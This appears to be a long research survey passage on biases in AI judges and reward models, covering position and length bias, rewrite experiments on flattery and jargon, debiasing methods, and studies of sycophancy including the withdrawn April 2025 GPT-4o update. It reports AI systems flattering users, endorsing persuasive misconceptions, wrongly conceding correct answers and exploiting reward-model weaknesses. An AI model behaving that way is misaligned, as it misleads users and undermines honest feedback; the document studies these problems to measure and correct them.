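- The order swap records a tie if the verdicts in the two orders disagree.
- The rubric asks the judge to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning as well as give a verdict.
- Step-by-step reasoning requires a written analysis before the verdict.
- The combined strategy puts the rubric and the reasoning in one prompt and runs it in both orders.

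The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, where either could be a tie.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
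| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. The evidence for Llama's 4.5-point gain is weaker, because the gain is no longer significant after correcting for the 20 comparisons Soumik tested. No strategy significantly helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study could not reliably detect gains smaller than about 4 to 5 points.

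With the combined strategy, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people more often but also gave more credit to filler, so these gains did not come from reducing length bias. On the padded pairs, Claude's lean moved from −0.12 to +0.14 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from +0.24 to +0.36. Soumik found no strategy that reliably lowered length bias across the judges. Step-by-step reasoning weakened the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

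Some of the improvement probably came from better use of ties. The human labels were ties in 24% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash called ties on 4% with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined strategy. Claude called ties on 24% with the plain prompt, the same share as people, but its low agreement with them suggests that many of those ties were on pairs where people had a preference. The combined strategy halved Claude's share of ties. Calling more ties doesn't guarantee better agreement, since GPT-4o's share rose from 4% to 21% with little effect on its agreement with people. A gain from calling ties more accurately is less useful for training methods that need a winner in every pair.

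The best strategy depends on the test as well as the judge. On LLMBar's clear-cut pairs, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. The combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, although it had helped on MT-Bench.

Switching to a stronger judge helps only partly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that stronger models in the Qwen3 and MiniMax families had less position and verbosity bias, but still had some. Which judge is stronger can also depend on the benchmark. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, but near the bottom on JudgeBench, which uses objective correctness.

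Norman and colleagues report that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance can't explain the whole gap, because if chance agreement were one third, as they suggest, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Their raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, and the kappa probably includes them.

### Repeated calls and panels

Voting removes noise but not bias, and even a very consistent judge can be biased. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges three to five times on the same comparisons. Test–retest reliability, where 1 means that a judge always repeats its verdicts, was 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.988 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first differed from an even split by 19.2 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

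A majority vote over repeated calls to either judge would therefore return nearly the same biased verdicts. Reliability was high partly because the researchers ran the judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports reliability above 0.95 also check for position bias.

Panels of different models can share a bias too. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people want advertisements to appear in a chatbot's answer. They took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with or without a "sponsored" label. People compared the versions on six questions, including which they preferred overall, and eight leading models judged the same pairs.

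The overall preference scores add up to 1 across the four positions, so a score of 0.25 means no preference. For unlabelled advertisements, people liked the late position best (0.352), ahead of the end (0.281). For labelled ones, they preferred the end (0.364) to the late position (0.252). The AI judges favoured the end in both conditions, with one exception for unlabelled advertisements. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end a score of 0.688 for unlabelled advertisements and 0.846 for labelled ones.

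The eight judges disagreed on many individual pairs, with an average kappa of about 0.4, and gave inconsistent verdicts on 31.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order within each pair. Even a majority vote of all eight, which should average out some of this inconsistency, predicted the human labels less accurately than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that Ai and colleagues had trained on human comparisons from the same benchmark. Before that training, Qwen3-8B had been less accurate than any of the eight.

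Qwen3-8B had the advantage of training on similar examples, but it still matched only 50.5% of the human labels for labelled advertisements and 55.8% for unlabelled ones. Guessing among the three options would match about 33%. The shared preference for the end is probably one reason the panel did worse, though Ai and colleagues did not measure how much it contributed.

When judges share a bias in a known direction, changing the voting rule can counteract it. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, summarises a study in which 14 models checked feedback on faulty Python programs. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting an item whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%.

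The stricter rule worked because the judges were too lenient. They recognised over 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones, according to the study's abstract in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*. The same rule would make judgements less accurate if the judges already rejected too many valid outputs, and choosing between the rules requires some human labels.

### Switching off a bias inside the judge

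A developer with access to a judge's weights can also edit its internal state while it runs. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this with 41 open-weight judges. At each layer of a language model, the internal state is a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers found a direction in this vector that carried information about length, then removed it. For a single direction $u$ of length 1 and an internal state $h$, the edited state is

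$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

This subtracts only the part of $h$ that lies along $u$. On the researchers' measure, length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers.

Attention heads are the parts of a model that pass information between different places in a text. Switching off the heads with the most influence on position bias reduced it by 33–54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by only about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, so the effect wasn't limited to the questions used to choose the heads.

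Yet removing the length direction did not make the judges agree with people more often. A judge that stops relying on length doesn't necessarily use a better criterion instead, and some of its earlier verdicts for longer answers would have been right.

Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that a judge's internal state often contains useful information about quality that its verdict doesn't reflect. To test this, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the internal state. On a part of LLMBar where the worse answer looks more appealing, the verdicts of 50 judges, averaged over both orders of the answers, matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the probe.

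That result overstates how much information about quality the judges contain, because always picking the shorter answer would score 79.9% on these pairs. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probe scored 68.6%, which is still much better than the judges' own verdicts. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%.

A further test compared the probe with simpler corrections, using six judges, four benchmarks and 256 human labels. The judges' ordinary verdicts were right 56.8% of the time, averaging over both orders gave 60.0%, and telling the judge to ignore length and position gave 61.7%. The probe reached 68.2%. On the two benchmarks where length strongly predicted the human label, it beat every alternative, including a majority vote over five calls, by 17 to 21 points. On the other two benchmarks, it had almost no advantage.

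Better labels also produced a better model in one experiment. Mukherjee and Sitaram used LLMBar pairs to train a small model with Direct Preference Optimization, then tested it on 80 unseen pairs. It scored 46.3% when trained on a judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. On RewardBench 2, another set of preference pairs, the probe's labels improved on the verdicts by only 1 to 3 points.

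The probe needs human labels from the kind of data it will be used on. A probe trained on some judges and applied to a different one raised agreement with people by 8 points on LLMBar but lowered it by 1 point on JudgeBench and 3 on RewardBench 2. Developers who use a closed model as a judge through its public interface can't apply either method, because they don't have access to the model's internal state.

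## Rewritten answers that isolate one feature at a time

Before correcting a labeller's apparent length or formatting bias, a developer needs to know whether the labeller responds to that feature or to something that usually comes with it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two by creating pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and compared the choices of people, reward models and AI judges on the same pairs.

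### Why one rewrite is not enough

The simplest measure of how a reward model treats a feature is the reward gap, the average score of answers with the feature minus the average score of answers without it. If $R$ is the score and $W$ is 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest, the gap is

$$E[R \mid W=1] - E[R \mid W=0]$$

If people who use jargon also tend to know more, this gap mixes the effect of jargon with the effect of knowledge, and more answers of the same kind won't separate them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore define the effect of a feature as the average change in score when an answer gains the feature and nothing else changes:

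$$E[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0))]$$

Here $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the feature. Natural data rarely contain both, so a language model has to write the missing one.

Rewriting introduces errors of its own. GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when told to change only one thing, and Reber and colleagues designed a test around this. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. Yet one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. Comparing the review with its rewrite would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

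To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the review a second time so that it began with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so comparing them gave the correct effect of zero. Across all the reviews, adding more typos pushed the reward gap and the single-rewrite estimate further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The side effects cancel if the rewriting model makes the same kinds of incidental change in both directions and those changes affect the score equally whether or not the answer has the feature. On several leading reward models of the time, the double-rewrite estimates of length's effect were much smaller than the reward gaps between long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like length bias may come from other differences between those answers.

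### Five kinds of altered answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method. GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer, rewrote it to add a feature, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The labellers compared the two rewrites, so both answers showed the effects of rewriting.

One of the paper's examples is about the health benefits of regular exercise. The plain answer contains only the statement that research has found several benefits. The flattering answer includes praise that adds no information about exercise, with remarks that the user is right to ask, that the question is insightful and that it is amazing how well exercise fits with good health.

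Some features are harder to isolate than this. The instruction for length was to make the answer longer but "change *nothing* else", which no writer could follow exactly. For vagueness, the first rewrite touched on many aspects of the topic without detail, and the second went deeper into the most relevant one. These differ in content as well as style, so a labeller who picks the specific answer may be choosing it because it is more informative. The paper also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. This is probably a copying error, because if that instruction had been used, both answers in those pairs could have been lists.

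### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if a model picks the altered answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of the human annotators. Over $N$ pairs, the paper's two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model picks the altered answer, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. The model's skew should be close to people's, and its miscalibration should be close to zero. A skew of 50% is not necessarily ideal, because people may have good reasons to like or dislike a feature.

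A model can match people's skew and still contradict them often, as in this invented example with 100 pairs:

| | People chose the altered answer | People chose the plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose the altered answer | 30 | 20 |
| Model chose the plain answer | 20 | 30 |

The model and the people each chose the altered answer 50 times, so both have a skew of 50%. But they disagreed on 40 pairs, which makes the miscalibration 40%.

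Like raw agreement, miscalibration needs a chance baseline. If a model with a skew of $m$ and people with a skew of $h$ made unrelated choices, it would be

$$m(1-h) + h(1-m)$$

In the example this is 50%, so a miscalibration of 40% is only slightly better than chance.

### Reward models and AI judges against people

The study used 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The questions for vagueness were about language technology research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault.

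Three people judged each pair. Crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four features, and three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. The three AI judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The table gives averages for the reward models. Its last column applies the formula for unrelated choices to the two skews.

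| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration | Expected if choices were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% | about 19% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% | 53% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% | 49% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | roughly 10–20% | above 50% | 57–59% |
| Flattery | slightly below people's | about 50% | 40.6% | about 50% |

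People's skew for vagueness and the limit on miscalibration for length follow from the averages that Bharadwaj and colleagues report across features.

Reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did, and vague answers at least three times as often. The low miscalibration for lists is weak evidence that the models match people, because even unrelated choices would conflict on only about 19% of pairs. On jargon, the reward models predicted people's individual choices no better than a biased coin would have.

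The AI judges differed most from the reward models on flattery. The judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the human figure is about 10 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The judges' choices differed from people's most often on length and vagueness.

The reward models' skew for flattery was close to people's, but their miscalibration was still 40.6%. The human labels may partly explain this. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, leaving out ties. Three people flipping coins would score 75% on average. The annotators scored 74.1% on flattery and 71.9% on length, so they agreed no more than chance about when to prefer the altered answer. No model can predict a near-random majority,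 so the comparison of skews is better evidence about flattery than the miscalibration.

Agreement was higher for jargon (77.3%), lists (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%). But the researchers did the annotation for vagueness themselves, and they knew what the study was testing and probably shared a view of what a good answer to a technical question looks like.

### Tracing the preferences to the training data

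Bharadwaj and colleagues then checked whether the reward models could have learned these preferences from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, when only one answer was structured as a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, they favoured that one 54.4% of the time.

Jargon shows why natural data can mislead. In the training data, answers with jargon won slightly more often than they lost, but when the researchers isolated jargon, people chose the answer with it only 20.9% of the time. Jargon may often come with expertise, which people want. The two samples also had different annotators and questions, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

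The researchers also calculated how strongly the difference in a feature between two answers correlated with the choice between them. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for human labels and +0.36 for the reward models' choices. On average, people slightly favoured answers with less of a feature, while the reward models clearly favoured answers with more of it. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may magnify small imbalances in their training data, but they did not test this by training reward models on data without the imbalances.

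*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) provides more direct evidence about what reward models learn. The researchers trained a small reward model 25 times on each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, leaving out different annotators each time. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of the other five, so they could compare how well the model predicted the same label with and without having seen it.

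The reward models relied too heavily on simple cues such as length and compliance with the request when they judged unseen pairs. On PRISM, whose answers came from 21 language models, the reward models had also learned which language models people tended to prefer, and they often failed on unseen pairs where a usually unpopular one had won. This supports the idea that reward models turn patterns in their training data into general rules. But the evidence about individual features is correlational, because Verhoeven and colleagues did not change one feature at a time.

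### Retraining on pairs where the altered answer loses

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training examples that change one feature of an answer. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. Each new training pair consists of the original winner and the altered loser. If the feature adds nothing of value, the original label is still correct, so the researchers needed no new human labels.

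They continued training the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. For lists and jargon, they also added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena so that the training data would not be too unusual. On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

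The averages conceal large differences between features. The table shows changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
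| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Miscalibration fell clearly only for vagueness and jargon. After retraining to reduce length bias, the reward models picked longer answers less often, but their choices differed from people's almost as often as before.

For lists and flattery, the correction moved the models' preferences away from people's. The models' skew was already equal to people's or below it, and retraining lowered it further. This was predictable because the altered answer loses in every new pair, so a reward model can learn that lists are bad instead of learning that they don't matter. Also adding the feature to the winning answer in some pairs might prevent this, since the feature would then no longer predict which answer loses.

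In the training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answer, so a reward model could learn to penalise the marks of rewriting as well as the feature. That would not distort the reported results, because both answers in each test pair are rewrites, but it could affect how the model scores ordinary answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, and the RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%. One round of retraining can therefore reduce several biases with little loss in benchmark score, at least on questions like these. All were single-turn and in English, so the study can't show whether flattery has more influence in a long conversation.

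### Flattery against a real difference in quality

The benchmark in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that flattery matters less when one answer is clearly better. The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had already labelled. For features such as flattery, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The researchers then measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

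Among the judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, flattery overturned 8.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, compared with 14.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 39.7% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It overturned between 10.5% and 20.5% of the correct verdicts of seven reward models. Attractive formatting had a larger effect on most of them, overturning 22.1% of Claude's correct verdicts and between 20.4% and 50.2% of the reward models'.

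The two studies are compatible. The answers in each of Bharadwaj and colleagues' flattery pairs have nearly the same content, so praise can decide which one the judge prefers, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' pairs praise has to outweigh a difference in quality. A judge that nearly always picks the more flattering of two equally good answers may still recognise the better answer when the difference is large. Close cases also matter for preference labels, because many training pairs contain two answers of similar quality from the same model.

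Zhou and colleagues' figures may be too low or too high. They kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human label, which left 295 of 500 flattery pairs. This check removes pairs that the rewriting spoiled, but also pairs where flattery would have fooled a strong judge.

Rewriting an answer can change a verdict for reasons unrelated to the added feature. Across all the features tested on one Skywork reward model, 288 correct verdicts became wrong and 243 wrong verdicts became correct. This imbalance was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.056), although the model's headline figure was 11.4%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, so the shift was almost certainly towards wrong verdicts.

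### Does the correction work elsewhere?

Retraining on extra data can improve a reward model even if the data don't target any bias, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had no comparison group to rule this out. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used much the same method on three other reward models and, for comparison, retrained a second copy of each on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

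They also automated the search for features to target. They used a language model to suggest features that might explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another, then tested each feature by adding it to the lower-scored answer and removing it from the higher-scored one. The suspicious features they found included padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details and giving precise ranges of uncertainty.

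The table shows accuracy on two sets of test pairs in which superficial features favour the worse answer. JudgeBiasBench is Zhou and colleagues' benchmark.

| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary extra data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork V2 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
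| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced between 60% and 71% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs produced most of the gain in FsfairX and RM-Mistral. So the method has an effect that extra ordinary data cannot reproduce, but a study that doesn't compare the two is likely to overstate it. Skywork V2, the newest of the three reward models, gained very little from either kind of data.

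Flattery was again difficult to correct. On RewardHackBench's flattery questions, ordinary extra data lowered the accuracy of all three reward models. The targeted pairs raised accuracy from 68.6% to 72.4% for FsfairX and from 77.6% to 78.6% for RM-Mistral, but lowered it from 79.5% to 77.1% for Skywork.

### Correcting a reward model without retraining it

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that some newer reward models already penalise length too much. They had reward models choose between a wrong and a correct answer to school mathematics questions, with the correct answer either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent length bias, did worse with padding, sometimes choosing a concise wrong answer over the padded correct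 one. Retraining such a model on pairs where the longer answer loses could make this worse.

Their own correction removes the direction that represents length from the reward model's internal state, much as Mukherjee and Sitaram did with AI judges. It reduced both kinds of error because it weakens the model's response to length, whether positive or negative. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

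The same approach failed on flattery, which Fein and colleagues tested as agreement with a user's suggested answer. They used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured agreeing with it 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Agreeing with a false claim is a different behaviour from praising a question, so a reward model may resemble people on one but not the other.

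Two methods from 2026 also avoid retraining. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes editing only a reward model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score, and choosing for each new dataset which features to correct. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for features such as length, bold text and exclamation marks while the model is scoring answers.

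### When a corrected score moves the bias elsewhere

Bharadwaj et al. and He et al. both tested their corrected reward models on fixed sets of answers. But a language model trained with a reward model writes new answers, and may learn to exploit another weakness in the reward model. Lamparth, Fein et al. (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small Llama model with a simple length correction, which subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward model's score.

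With the strongest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed when the researchers trained the model without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which makes answers longer, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly anyway. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the correction had worked.

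They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that goes too far or shifts the bias to another feature, because the outcome depends partly on the language model the developer trains. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select from their answers, and then checking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs can show which feature a reward model responds to, but a developer would still need a test like this before relying on the correction.

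## Whether human preference data rewards sycophancy

Biases towards flattery and agreement were among the hardest to correct in reward models, so their source matters. The usual explanation is that people like to hear that they are right, and their labels therefore favour agreeable answers. A model trained on those labels learns sycophancy, which means it agrees with or praises users when it should correct them or stay neutral. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided much of the early evidence for this explanation, but two studies from late 2026 question how much sycophancy it accounts for.

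### What annotators rewarded in HH-RLHF

Sharma and colleagues showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. The companies had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in the labels.

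They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the human label from these comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is the weight annotators seem to give the feature when all the others are equal. Using only the 23 features, the regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels correctly. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, took the full text as input and reached about 72%.

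Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors that people would prefer a reply, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. No single feature had a large effect, and the strongest raised a reply's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred.

This shows that annotators rewarded agreement, but not that they rewarded it when the user was wrong. GPT-4 judged which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". Suggesting meatless recipes to a vegetarian would count as agreement on this measure, and so would confirming a true statement. The regression also includes truthfulness as a separate feature, so the estimated effect of agreement is for replies that GPT-4 considered equally truthful.

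### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

A second experiment tested agreement that was clearly wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, for example that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker. In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of answer:

- a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me."
- a correction that explains why the user is wrong
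- a sycophantic answer that argues persuasively for the misconception

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels, the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it comes from comparing a persuasive paragraph with a single short sentence. Many reward models would score the paragraph higher for its length and detail, whatever it argued. The sycophantic answers also had an advantage over the corrections that included an explanation. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest. The experiment therefore measures how well a reward model judges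 unusually persuasive sycophantic answers, which is harder than judging ordinary chatbot answers.

For each misconception, five crowd workers also compared the sycophantic answer with the explained correction, without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These workers did not necessarily hold the misconception themselves, so a vote for the sycophantic answer probably means that they were fooled rather than flattered. Real users who believe the misconception might be more drawn to agreement. A similar doubt applies to the reward model's 45%. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, so the reward model may simply have made the same error on the hardest ones.

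When the researchers added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, the same reward model selected answers that were less sycophantic. This suggests that the model could identify some of the better answers but did not score them highest by default.

Sharma and colleagues then measured how optimising answers for the reward model's score affects sycophancy, and the results were mixed. The simplest method is to generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. With up to 32 answers from an ordinary helpful model, this reduced two kinds of sycophancy: shifting an answer towards the user's suggestion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

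Claude 2's reward model did much worse when the answers came from a model that the researchers had told to argue for misconceptions. They generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. The reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for a perfect selector, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one.

Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and tailor feedback to their opinions during reinforcement learning. But it was already sycophantic when this stage began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed too. They argue that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but the sycophancy remained.

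### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, had noticed a problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

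The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

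Human feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at this stage and sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". If users' ratings had made the model more agreeable, asking other users for similar ratings was unlikely to reveal the problem.

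This case shows that a developer with a lot of human feedback can end up with a very sycophantic model, but it is weaker evidence about preference labels. A thumbs-up is a user's reaction to one answer in their own conversation, whereas a preference label compares answers, often under written instructions. OpenAI also describes its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published a test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, or said what its primary reward signal consisted of. If that signal came partly from preference labels, those labels may have been limiting sycophancy.

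### Whether the user was right

Sharma and colleagues' regression treated all agreement the same. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated deserved from undeserved agreement. This Meta team sampled HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept the 41,783 conversations in which the user made a claim. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other categories. It then rated each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user).

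If $s$ is an answer's score on this scale, the agreeability gap is

$$P(s_{\text{preferred}} > s_{\text{other}}) - P(s_{\text{preferred}} < s_{\text{other}})$$

A gap of zero means that people chose the more agreeable answer as often as the less agreeable one. The grader also flagged inappropriate agreement, which is failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and inappropriate pushback, which is challenging a claim that doesn't need correcting. The last two rows of the table show the same kind of gap for these faults.

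| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Agreeability gap (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement (points) | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in inappropriate pushback (points) | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

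People preferred agreeable answers on average, but often in cases where the user was right. The next table shows the agreeability gap in percentage points for some kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
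| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

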